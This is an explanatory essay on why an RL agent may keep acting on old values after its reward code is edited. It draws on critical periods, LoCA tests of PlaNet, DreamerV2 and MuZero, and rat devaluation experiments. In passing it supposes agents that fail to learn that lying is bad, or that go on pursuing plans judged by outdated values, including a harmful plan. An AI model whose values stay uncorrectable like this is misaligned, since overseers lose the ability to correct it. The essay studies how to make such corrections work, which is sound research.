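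The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem* reports that some neuroscientists think simple tests of rodent behaviour reveal little about how psychedelics work, though its examples mainly concern anxiety and depression. Shadani, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psilocybin modulates social behaviour in male and female mice*, found that the drug's social effects differed by sex and over time. A week after a dose, females spent relatively more time with a familiar mouse than a new one, while males showed no such change. The study did not test social reward learning, so it does not overturn the 2025 failure to replicate.

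If the 2019 and 2023 results are correct, they show only that adult mice became able to learn a new preference. Nobody tested whether the mice lost or revised one they had learned when young. Adults may also find company less rewarding, in which case the reward function has changed with age. The changes in the nucleus accumbens suggest that learning is at least part of the cause.

There is less evidence in people. In a small trial in 2013, men who took the drug valproate learned to name musical notes better than men who took a placebo, but the trial again tested perception. BrainFacts' *Psychedelics Can Reopen Periods of Heightened Brain Plasticity* describes the idea that the setting determines which critical period a psychedelic reopens. For example, a stroke patient might take MDMA during intensive physical therapy to relearn how to walk. Better recovery in a trial would not by itself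 show that a critical period had reopened, because the drug might help in other ways.

### Critical periods in artificial networks

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto tried something like the kitten experiment on an image classifier. They trained it on blurred pictures, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered. After 140 blurred passes, its final error rate was about 18 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a network that had seen only sharp pictures. Turning the early pictures upside down did almost no lasting damage.

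This network had no inhibitory neurons, perineuronal nets or hormones, and nobody had programmed a critical period into it. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), Michael Kleinman, Achille and Soatto looked for a simpler cause in linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. These networks also had critical periods, which depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data. Kleinman and his colleagues traced these periods to competition between sources of information.

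A toy example with two eyes shows how this can happen. Each eye gives an equally noisy view of the same signal, and the network estimates the signal as a weighted sum of the two views. If the noise has half the variance of the signal, the best weight for each eye is 0.4. If the right eye is closed during early training, the left eye's weight rises to 0.67, the best value for one eye alone, while the right eye's stays near 0. When the right eye opens, the network already recovers most of the signal from the left eye, but adding weight to the right eye would still reduce the error.

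With one layer and a learning rate of 0.1, the right eye's weight rises by about 0.033 at the first step, however small it was before. With two layers, its overall weight is the product of two weights, one from each layer. If each is 0.01, the product is 0.0001. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so the first step raises the product by only about 0.000007, nearly 5,000 times less than with one layer. The right eye could eventually catch up, but if training ends before then, the effect of closing it is permanent.

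Changes to the training objective can also come too late to have the intended effect. In 2019, Aditya Golatkar, Achille and Soatto studied a common penalty that discourages large weights. It helped networks perform well on new data if the researchers applied it early in training, even if they later removed it. Adding it only after the early phase had no such benefit. Networks that finished training without the penalty could therefore perform better on new data than networks that finished training with it.

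These networks learned to classify pictures and had no rewards or goals. But a critic also learns from errors, and similar competition could affect it. For example, if an agent already predicts a penalty from people's annoyance, it would have little error left from which to learn that lying itself is bad. This is a guess that none of these experiments tested.

### Writing a critical period as code

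If evolution specified a critical period, a programmer could write one too. Here is a toy version of imprinting:

```
if age_in_hours < 48 and something_moves:
    mother = 0.9 * mother + 0.1 * current_view
reward = similarity(current_view, mother)
```

The variable `mother` is a stored picture that starts as a rough outline of a hen. Whenever something moves in the first 48 hours, the picture shifts a tenth of the way towards what the chick sees. After 20 sightings of a red box, the original outline makes up only 12 per cent of the picture. The chick then gets a reward for staying near the box. Its attachment to the box is consistent with the reward function, which now contains a picture mostly of the box.

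A reader of this code could see when the period ends but, as with the spider detector, not what the chick has learned. The effect of an edit would depend on the chick's age. Changing 48 to 72 would let a 60-hour-old chick learn for another 12 hours but would not affect a 100-hour-old chick. A programmer could instead replace the stored picture, which would change the reward immediately at any age, but the chick would still need new experience before its learned values changed to match.

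A limited critical period can be useful. A chick usually sees its mother first, and if its learned image of her kept changing, it might later become attached to a fox. Programmers might similarly want an AGI to learn whom to care about from a few trusted people and then protect what it had learned, although this would also preserve any mistakes.

The image classifier's critical period came from the way the network learned. Its code set no age limit, so a programmer could not have found the period by looking for one there. Achille and his colleagues found it by training many networks and ending the blur at different times.

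## How a changed reward reaches an agent's decisions

After someone edits its reward code, an agent can keep acting on its old values. Whether and how quickly its behavior reflects the edit depends mainly on what it uses to choose actions.

### Looking up stored values

After three trips, the agent in the corridor example valued the start at 0.5 and the corridor at 0.875. The agent has cached these values and looks them up instead of working out where its actions lead. Now the programmer changes the reward for the berry from 1 to −1.

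| After trip | Reward for the berry | Value of the start | Value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.69 | −0.06 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.31 | −0.53 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.11 | −0.77 |

On the first trip after the edit, the value of the start goes up. When the agent steps into the corridor, the start's value moves from 0.5 halfway toward the corridor's old value of 0.875. The corridor's value drops only when the agent reaches the berry. The start's value falls on the next trip and turns negative on the one after that. If the agent could stay at the start for a reward of 0, it would still set off and eat three bad berries before it chose to stay.

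The delay grows with distance from the berry, because the drop in value moves back only one step per trip. With ten rooms between the start and the berry, the start's value would not begin to fall until the eleventh trip. Some methods shorten the delay by passing each error back over many steps at once, but the agent still has to walk the route.

Reduced exploration can make the delay much longer. De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, put a goal worth 100 in one corner of a nine-by-nine grid and moved it to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. An ordinary Q-learning agent took 256 episodes on average to settle on a new route after the first move. After the second and third moves, it failed to settle within 300 episodes because it had almost stopped exploring. Their version detects a sudden change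 in its total reward, then returns to full exploration and learns faster from large errors. It settled after 136 to 175 episodes.

That agent has to detect the change for itself. In a simulated road junction, it missed a change when traffic became lighter, because the new rewards were within the range it was used to. A programmer who edits reward code knows when the change happened and can increase exploration again by hand.

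### Planning ahead

A planner can react much faster if it runs the current reward code on its predictions. From the start, it predicts that walking on leads to the berry, passes the predicted berry to the code and gets −1, so it stays where it is without tasting any bad berries. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) points out that such a planner can use the same world model for different reward functions with no further adaptation.

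This works only if the code can score a situation that hasn't happened yet. If the reward comes from a person pressing a button, the planner has no code to run. The berry also has to be within the planner's range. A planner that looked one step ahead from the start would reach only the corridor, where the reward is 0.

Many planners learn to predict reward instead, as part of their world model. If one of these learned about the berry at the same rate as the cached agent, it would predict a reward of 0.875 after the first three trips and −0.06 after one bad berry. Because it works out the value of the start from this prediction each time, it would then stay at home, however long the corridor was. It could learn about the bad berry without walking the corridor if the programmer put it down next to the berry.

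Other planners look a few steps ahead and then use a learned value function to judge what comes after. Suppose such a planner looks one step ahead, and the programmer repeatedly places it in the corridor until the corridor's value is close to −1. When the agent is at the start, it predicts the corridor and avoids it. But in a yard outside the room, it predicts only the room and goes in, because every place it has not revisited keeps its outdated value, which for the room is 0.5.

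Byrnes's brain-like AGI also judges plans with a learned value function, but that function would rate thoughts rather than squares on a map. If the agent thinks of the berry whenever it considers entering the room, a lower value for berries should discourage it from entering, wherever it is when it considers the plan. But it might also have learned to like the room for its own sake, and a few bad berries in the corridor would not change that. How much an edit changes the agent's values would depend on what the agent is thinking about when it receives the new reward.

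### Storing visits separately from rewards

A successor representation lies between cached values and planning. The agent stores where it expects to go separately from how rewarding each place is. Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, define M(s, a, s′) as the number of visits the agent expects to make to situation s′ after taking action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. The value of the action is then:

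Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

The sum runs over every situation s′, and R(s′) is the reward for being there. The agent can learn M with a method much like TD learning. The expected visits to s′ are 1 if the agent is there now and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the visits to s′ it expects from the next situation onwards.

In the corridor example, a fully trained agent expects one visit each to the room, the corridor and the berry. The value of setting off is the sum of their rewards, 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Once the agent has recorded a reward of −1 for the berry, the same sum gives −1, and the agent doesn't need to walk the route again.

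Kulkarni and his colleagues trained a neural network agent in a small maze, then raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 3 and let the agent relearn only the rewards. Its estimate of future reward from the far corner of the maze quickly rose to the new level. But this was an easy case, because the best route stayed the same.

Expected visits depend on how the agent behaves, so they can be wrong when the best route changes. Suppose the room's left door leads to the corridor and a berry worth 1, and its right door leads to a pantry where the agent can take either a nut worth 0.5 or a pear worth 0. In training, the agent learned to take the nut in the pantry, so its expected visits for the right door include the nut but not the pear.

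An edit raises the pear's reward to 2, and the agent learns of the change. In the pantry, it would take the pear. But at the start, it still values the right door at 0.5 and the left at 1, so it goes left and never reaches the pantry. A planner would compare the nut with the pear again when making its predictions, and would go right. Some researchers split values into components that they can reweight, but this method has a similar limit.

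### Tests with a change in one place

Researchers have tested whether artificial agents that learn of a changed reward adjust their decisions in places they haven't revisited, much as psychologists test animals and people. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it and applied it to more agents.

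The environment has two goals that are far apart. The first goal is inside a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave. Training has three phases.

| Phase | Reward at the first goal | Reward at the second goal | Where the agent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the zone around the first goal |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

Nobody tells the agent about the change. In phase 2, it can discover that the first goal now gives a reward of 1, but it can't go anywhere else. At intervals, the researchers freeze its learning and test it from starting points across the environment. It should now head for the second goal, since it learned in phase 1 how to reach that goal and that it gives a reward of 2. To pass, an agent must do nearly as well as possible in both of the first two phases. Phase 3 shows whether a failing agent can learn the new task at all once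 it can move around freely.

Wan and colleagues began with simple agents in a grid, where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Three of the agents were planners that stored their knowledge in tables and learned about equally well in phase 1. The only planner that passed picked a random square from the whole grid after each step and recalculated its value from the world model, so the changed reward eventually affected the values of squares everywhere. The second planner recalculated only the value of the square it was on, which in phase 2 was always near the first goal. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead instead of one.

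Both failing planners did worse than Sarsa, an agent with cached values and no world model. Sarsa kept walking to the first goal and collected 1 each time, while the failing planners mostly wandered back and forth and got nothing. The planner that updated only its own square probably approached the zone and then turned back because squares outside the zone kept their high values while those inside had dropped. Updating only some of its values therefore left this planner with less reward than Sarsa, whose behaviour had not changed at all.

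The researchers then tested two well-known agents that use neural networks, PlaNet and DreamerV2. PlaNet searches through predicted futures for a good sequence of actions. DreamerV2 trains an actor and a critic on sequences generated by its world model. Each agent controlled a simulated arm with two joints, received only small images of it as input, and earned reward for holding the tip of the arm on one of two targets. Both did well in phase 1 and failed in phase 2.

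| Agent | Passed phase 2? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | No | No world model to spread the news |
| Planner that updates random squares | Yes | |
| Planner that updates its own square | No | Old values everywhere else |
| Planner with a two-step model | No | Predictions that assume its old behaviour |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2, old experience kept | No | Old rewards mixed with new ones |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2, old experience cleared | No | Forgot the rest of the environment |

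MuZero had already failed the 2020 version of the test, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. That version measured roughly how many training steps an agent lost in phase 3 before it reliably went to the second goal. A perfect planner would lose none. MuZero lost about 2,200 at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. Wan and colleagues consider this a poor measure of how far an agent is from perfect planning, because other skills also speed up retraining. MuZero's loss does show that it had not fully adapted by the end of phase 2.

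### Four ways to fail

Wan and colleagues identify four causes of failure. The first is a value function that the agent updates only for places it has just visited. They think this partly explains the result for MuZero, which is the closest of the tested agents to a planner like Byrnes's. MuZero searches several steps ahead, then uses its value function to evaluate the situations at the end of the search. It trains that function on targets it calculated at the time of each experience and stored in memory. During phase 2, the stored targets for places outside the zone don't change, so replaying them only reinforces the old values.

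The second cause is a model that assumes the agent will keep behaving as it did before, which is also the weakness of successor representations. Van Seijen and colleagues measured this effect in a grid by making the model predict further ahead. The agent lost about 1,700 steps of training with a one-step model, which doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. It lost 25,000 with a two-step model and 35,000 with a five-step model. An untrained agent that started phase 3 with the five-step model also lost about 35,000, so the first agent's earlier training didn't help.

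The other two causes concern memory. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train their world models on a large store of past experience, which still contains the old rewards after an edit. A network trained on a mixture of old and new rewards tends to predict roughly their average. If half the records for the first goal have a reward of 4 and half have 1, the average is 2.5, still more than the 2 available at the second goal. The old records would have to fall below a third of the first goal's records before the second goal looked better. When it kept its old experience, DreamerV2 did badly even in phase 3, and much longer training did not help.

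Clearing the store creates the opposite problem. The researchers emptied it at the start of phase 2 and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement from that phase. DreamerV2 then predicted the right reward at the first goal but the wrong rewards everywhere else. Training on only one place had overwritten what the network had learned about the others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

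### Later remedies

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids both memory problems. When the agent stores a new experience and already has enough from nearby, it deletes the oldest nearby one. Old rewards near the first goal soon disappear, while the records of other places remain. The agent learns what counts as nearby during an early period of random movement, by noting which situations are one step apart.

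With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler neural planner all passed the test. In the hill-climbing task, the simpler planner needed about 30,000 stored experiences, compared with the 4.5 million held in the standard memory. But exploration was easy in all these tasks, and the arm could reach a target in about 25 actions. The researchers do not assume the method will work in larger environments or for longer plans.

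In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) gave an agent a separate reward predictor for each region of its environment. When the agent meets an unexpected reward, it clears the old records for that region and retrains only that predictor. These agents adapted faster than agents that used local forgetting, including in harder tests with noisy rewards and slippery ground. The agent divides the environment into regions by how much reward they give, which suits a test with two separate goals. This approach might work less well with a reward for honesty, which could apply to almost anything the agent does.

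Another approach is to prepare the agent for changes. In *Adaptive World Models*, Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024) trained simulated animals whose task kept changing, for example from standing to running or doing a flip. An ordinary Dreamer agent failed, but a modified one largely succeeded by inferring the current task from its recent experience and passing this to its world model, actor and critic. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) trained a second network to adjust a world model after a few episodes in a new environment, including ones with different rewards. Both methods train the agent on a range of similar variations, so they may not help with a reward unlike any it has practised.

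Fewer such tests have used real robots. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car adapted to a change in its handling within about 10,000 steps, but it leaves changes of reward to future work. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot learns its reward function from demonstrations, so the reward shifts quickly early in training. The robot then succeeded about 30 percentage points more often when it planned than when it followed its learned policy. Once the reward had settled, the policy did better. A developer might therefore let an agent rely on planning for a while after an edit, then return to its faster learned policy.

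*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cautions that LoCA is a narrow test. It changes one reward in one place and divides the agent's experience into separate episodes. An agent that passes may still lack a general ability to revise its knowledge selectively. Failures are more informative than passes, since the agents that failed had a world model and all the facts they needed, in environments far simpler than an office or a laboratory.

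### After an edit

Unless the agent plans with the current reward code, a developer has to do more than edit the code to change the agent's decisions. One option is to expose the agent to situations where the reward has changed. If the agent has a learned reward predictor and a good planner, a few encounters with the new reward may be enough. An agent with cached values also has to go repeatedly through the states that lead to the new reward, and it may need extra exploration to try anything it has learned to avoid. Learning this way could cause harm in the real world. If the edit adds a penalty for a dangerous action, for example, the agent would have to take that action to learn about the penalty.

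The developer can instead replay old experience under the new reward. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues did part of this for PlaNet and DreamerV2. These agents learn from whole sequences, so the researchers kept the recorded movements but blanked out the old rewards. A developer with the edited reward code could run it on these records to fill in the new rewards.

For the cached agent in the corridor, replaying one recorded trip three times with the berry at −1 would have the same effect as three real trips. Replaying it backwards would be faster, because the corridor's value would drop before the agent updates the start's value, which would reach −0.16 after two replays. But the records have to contain whatever the new code measures. If the code penalises noise and nobody recorded any sound, the penalty can't be calculated. Old records may also contain little information about a route that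 only the new reward makes worthwhile.

If the agent has a good world model, the developer can use it to recalculate the value function throughout the environment, as the successful grid planner did one square at a time. With a larger agent, the developer could do this only for a sample of situations, and any mistakes in the world model would carry over into the new values. The developer would also have to retrain the actor, which may otherwise keep taking the actions it learned from the old values.

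Whichever method the developer uses, they then need to test the agent, with learning switched off, in places it hasn't visited since the edit. When DreamerV2 lost its old experience, it still correctly predicted the new reward at the first goal, so a test there would not have revealed a problem.

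## Outcome devaluation experiments in animals and people

The test that DreamerV2 failed resembles one that psychologists have given rats since the early 1980s. In an outcome devaluation experiment, they make a reward worthless after training and see whether the animal stops working for it.

### The procedure

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever that sometimes drops a food pellet into a tray. The researchers then take the lever away and make the pellets less valuable to the rat. They either feed the rat until it is full, or let it eat some pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill and leaves it disgusted by the pellets. Finally, they return the lever, which no longer delivers food, and count the presses.

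The test has to be unrewarded because researchers want to know what the rat does before it can learn from the devalued pellets. If presses still produced pellets, a rat with only a cached value for pressing would get something disgusting each time, and the value would soon fall, as it did for the agent in the corridor. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as rats without one in the unrewarded test, but pressed less when the lever delivered pellets again.

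Illness might also make a rat press less by making it sluggish or nervous. To rule this out, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another for free. They then taught half the rats to dislike the lever food and the other half to dislike the free food. In the unrewarded test, the first group pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the first group must have remembered which food the lever produced.

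In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After he devalued the food, the rats with less training pressed less than rats whose food was still good, but the rats with more training pressed just as much. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second kind a habit.

Longer training does not always produce a habit. In the 1980s, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats with two actions, each earning a different food, were still sensitive to devaluation after a lot of training. There is also some evidence that going to the food tray remains sensitive to devaluation when pressing the lever no longer is.

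### Two systems in competition

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain this pattern with two systems that learn side by side, one that plans and one that looks up cached values. For each action, behavior follows the system whose value estimate is less uncertain.

The planner's value estimates are more certain early in training because it can use each new experience to re-evaluate every action at once, while cached values are updated one step at a time. Neither system's estimates ever become completely certain, because the task might change. The planner also makes small errors at each step it looks ahead, however much experience it has, while looking up a cached value doesn't require this calculation.

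In a toy version, the planner's uncertainty after n rewards is 0.2/n plus 0.004 for each step to the food, and the habit system's uncertainty is 1/n plus 0.005. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, and going to the tray is one.

| Action | Rewards so far | Planner's uncertainty | Habit system's uncertainty | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the lever | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 | Planner |
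| Pressing the lever | 500 | 0.0084 | 0.0070 | Habit |
| Going to the tray | 100 | 0.0060 | 0.0150 | Planner |
| Going to the tray | 500 | 0.0044 | 0.0070 | Planner |

The habit system takes control of the lever after about 267 rewards, while the planner keeps control of the tray. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience is spread over more possibilities, which hurts the habit system more than the planner. In simulations of this case, Daw and colleagues found that the planner kept control of the lever too.

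Experiments on brain damage support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, or to its dopamine supply, learned to press fairly normally, but their pressing remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex made even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. Each system can apparently control the behaviour without the other. There was much less evidence that the brain compares the two systems' uncertainty. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern of results without fitting exact response rates.

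On this account, a rat can know that the food is bad and still press the lever for it, because the knowledge is in the planner and the cached value of pressing doesn't change until the rat presses and gets the bad food.

### When the rat has to taste the food again

Even after short training, a rat often fails to adjust to a change in its hunger or thirst unless it has tasted the food or drink in that state before. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call learning from this earlier taste "incentive learning".

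Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, demonstrated incentive learning with two flavoured drinks. For six days, rats were thirsty one day and had free access to water the next. Half tried the drink only on thirsty days and half only on the other days. All then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for it. Before the unrewarded test, the researchers let half of each group drink as much water as they liked.

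| When the rat had first tried the drink | State in the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |

The rats in the second row had no need to drink, but pressed about as much as they had when thirsty. The rats in the first row had learned before training that the drink was less attractive without thirst, and they used this knowledge in the test. In a second experiment, rats earned one drink from a lever and another from a chain, and had tried only one of the drinks when they weren't thirsty. After drinking plenty of water, they cut back on the action that earned the drink they had tried without thirst. This suggests that they combined what they had learned about the drink with their knowledge of which action earned it.

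Many theories of planning would not predict this. A planner that ran the current reward function on its predictions would immediately assign a lower value to a drink when the animal isn't thirsty. These rats seem instead to have predicted the drink correctly and then looked up a stored value for it. Planning from a stored value is more flexible than a habit, but the value can still be out of date.

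Illness can have the same effect. Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after they had drunk sucrose, and only the rats that later tasted sucrose again pressed a lever less for it. Rescorla, however, found that a single illness reduced lever pressing and chain pulling even though the rats had not tasted the reward again.

The number of steps between the action and the food may explain this disagreement. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sucrose as the reward, half the rats received lithium chloride immediately and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the resulting illness with the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats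 treated immediately performed the second action less than the other group did, but performed the first just as much. In a later session where the actions earned sucrose, they soon did less of both.

In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after having the sucrose, and half of them then tasted it again. This additional taste reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. Tasting the sucrose again was enough to change the first step of the chain, without the rats having to repeat the chain.

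Balleine and colleagues think that actions close to the food depend on a direct association with it, which reflects the illness at once, while earlier actions depend on the value the animal has experienced. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food reduces the planning system's uncertainty about the food's value, so that system takes control from the habit system. If they are right, rats without a working habit system should not need to taste the food.

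Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, confirmed that reducing a rat's hunger had no detectable effect on its pressing for pellets unless it had eaten them before when it wasn't hungry. Long training seems to increase how much of this experience a rat needs. In a final experiment, the researchers gave heavily trained rats more of it, and it did affect their pressing. So at least some apparent habits can change without the animal having to repeat the action and find the result disappointing.

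### An immediate change in the value of salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, found a case where rats needed no such experience. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rat did not have to press anything. It soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some rats stayed pressed against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar, and a third signalled nothing.

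After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that create an intense need for salt, which none of the rats had felt before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salty water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more active.

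The researchers then gave the rats the strong salt solution again, and most of their reactions showed that they now liked it. But tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. After the rats had recovered, their attraction to the lever partly turned back into dislike, although they had not tasted the solution since. Their most recent experience of the solution had been pleasant, so a value cached from that experience should have stayed high.

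This result is hard to explain with TD learning. An earlier paper, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, models the same kind of result by letting the animal's current bodily state directly change the value of the cue.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes tries to reconcile the salt rats with the thirsty ones. He thinks the brain has many small predictors like the one for spiders, including one for the taste of salt. The innate circuits that receive its output also monitor whether the body needs salt. In toy code:

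```
salt_coming = salt_predictor(thoughts)
if short_of_salt:
    reward = reward + salt_coming
else:
    reward = reward - salt_coming
```

If the predictor outputs 0.9 when the lever appears, the reward is −0.9 for a well-fed rat and +0.9 for a salt-deprived one. The rat doesn't have to learn anything new, because the code already covers both states and the predictor already associates the lever with salt.

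Byrnes thinks this doesn't happen for the thirsty rats because the specific predictors respond only to what is about to happen. The salt lever was visible for eight seconds, and the salty water followed immediately. A rat that presses for a drink still has to walk to the drink, open a flap and start drinking. If the predictor outputs only 0.02 at the lever, changing its sign makes almost no difference, and the older value function determines what the rat does. Byrnes compares this to a person who writes a job application because someone they love wants them to find work. While checking the spelling, the person still wants the relationship, but their heart doesn't race.

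An early experiment by Balleine fits this explanation. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when full, but they rarely opened the flap to the food. Byrnes imagines them heading for the tray, losing interest as they got close, and later noticing the lever and starting again. But the flap might also have smelled of food. The two-action chain, where the last step again changed first, is better evidence that distance from the reward matters.

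Byrnes proposes the model but doesn't try to prove it. He also doubts that the division between planning and cached values, which neuroscientists borrowed from AI, is useful for understanding the brain. The salt experiment shows that an animal can reverse a learned dislike before it has any experience that contradicts it, but it doesn't show whether the rats planned ahead, used specific predictors or did something else.

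### Habits in people

Researchers have had trouble reproducing Adams's long-training effect in people, though Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty found it in 2009. They trained people to press buttons for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with three days of training kept pressing for that snack, while people with one day pressed less.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits this way in five experiments, described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). People responded to avoid something unpleasant in two of the experiments and to earn rewards in the other three, the last two of which used Tricomi's task. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* also reports no effect from five times as much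 training, although all in a single session. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues ran a larger study in four laboratories and again found no overall effect of training length.

People in these experiments often kept responding for rewards they no longer needed, even after short training. Pool and colleagues suggested that most of them had already formed as strong a habit as the task could measure. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) proposes instead that the researchers had not really devalued the reward. People who have eaten a lot of crisps may still want another one, and nobody can force them to eat what they earn. They may also be unsure what the researchers want them to do.

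The researchers in that study repeated the task with money instead of food and again found no effect of training length. A missing effect could fit either explanation, but the second weakens the evidence for habits in people, because someone who presses for a reward they still want is behaving sensibly.

The devaluation test may be part of the problem. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) tried an alternative in which the reward keeps its value but no longer depends on the response. A person acting out of habit should keep responding. After three days of training, this test was no better than devaluation at detecting habits.

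Time pressure seems to reveal habits more clearly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people learned two sets of responses, practised one more than the other, and then had to switch between them. When they answered within about half a second to a second, those with a lot of practice were more likely to give the practised response even when it was wrong. When they took two and a half to three seconds, this bias had almost gone. So practice had left a habit, but people could override it given time to think. People were told which response was correct, so the task did not test whether they noticed a change in the value of a reward.

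Laboratory training may also be too short or too concentrated. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits can take weeks or months to form, in familiar surroundings and with practice spread out over time. The researchers let people earn rewards through a phone app whenever they liked, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. This is one success after many failures, but the conditions were closer to those in which people form habits.

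### Changed rewards and changed routes

A person can also fail to adjust because they remember the wrong route to a reward. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared changes in the reward with changes in the route to it. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this type, in which people see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward.

Suppose the first sequence is A, B, C and ends in a reward of 10, and the second is X, Y, Z and ends in a reward of 1. People then see only the later pictures again, starting from B or Y. In one version, the rewards swap, so C gives 1 and Z gives 10. In the other, the routes swap, so B leads to Z for a reward of 1 and Y leads to C for a reward of 10. In both versions, X is now the better starting picture, but people haven't seen A or X since the change.

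| What the learner stores | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| A cached value for each picture | A | A |
| Expected visits and rewards, stored separately | X | A |
| Each step of the route, for planning | X | X |

The learner in the middle row uses a successor representation. It still predicts that A leads to C, so it chooses well if it has learned that the reward at C is now 1. It chooses badly if the reward at C is unchanged but A no longer leads there.

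Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. As *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes, people also had difficulty when they needed to change their actions along the way. Neither cached values alone nor perfect planning can explain the difference between rewards and routes, because cached values would fail to adjust to either change and perfect planning would adjust to both. People may use a mixture of methods.

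*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) compared 130 people who drank little alcohol with simulated learners. One of these learners was a planner that updated its knowledge of rewards three times as fast as its knowledge of routes. Such a planner would also adjust better to changed rewards than to changed routes, so the difference between the two conditions is not enough to show that people store expected visits.

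The result is mildly encouraging for a programmer, because editing reward code changes the rewards but not the routes. The edit can still change which route is best, as in the pantry example.

### What an edit would have to reach

None of these experiments rewrote an animal's innate reward function. The injections presumably leave a rat's rule for salt intact and change its input, the rat's bodily state. Feeding a rat until it is full also changes an input. An edit to reward code would replace the rule itself, a change that evolution may never have prepared the brain to handle. The experiments are still useful evidence about the next stage, in which a change in what something is worth has to affect behaviour the animal has already learned.

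The reaction to something imminent can adjust to the change immediately, as the salt rats' reaction did. In a brain-like AGI built to Byrnes's model, this would require reward code that reads a specific prediction. For example, editing the code to penalise a prediction of injury could deter the agent from an action just before it hurt someone. A plan that would injure someone next month might produce almost no such prediction, so the agent would judge the plan by its old values.

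An agent may need to experience the outcome under the new reward before it changes the earlier steps of a behaviour, but it need not repeat the whole behaviour. A rat that tasted the sucrose again changed how often it performed the first action of the chain, and an agent might similarly need to experience a penalty in only a few safe settings. The results with thirsty rats suggest that this experience can come before training. A programmer who expected to change a reward later could write both versions into the code from the start, add a switch that the agent can observe, and train the agent under each setting. Moving the switch would then resemble a change from thirst to no thirst in a rat that had tried the drink in both states. This method would not help with an edit that nobody had anticipated.

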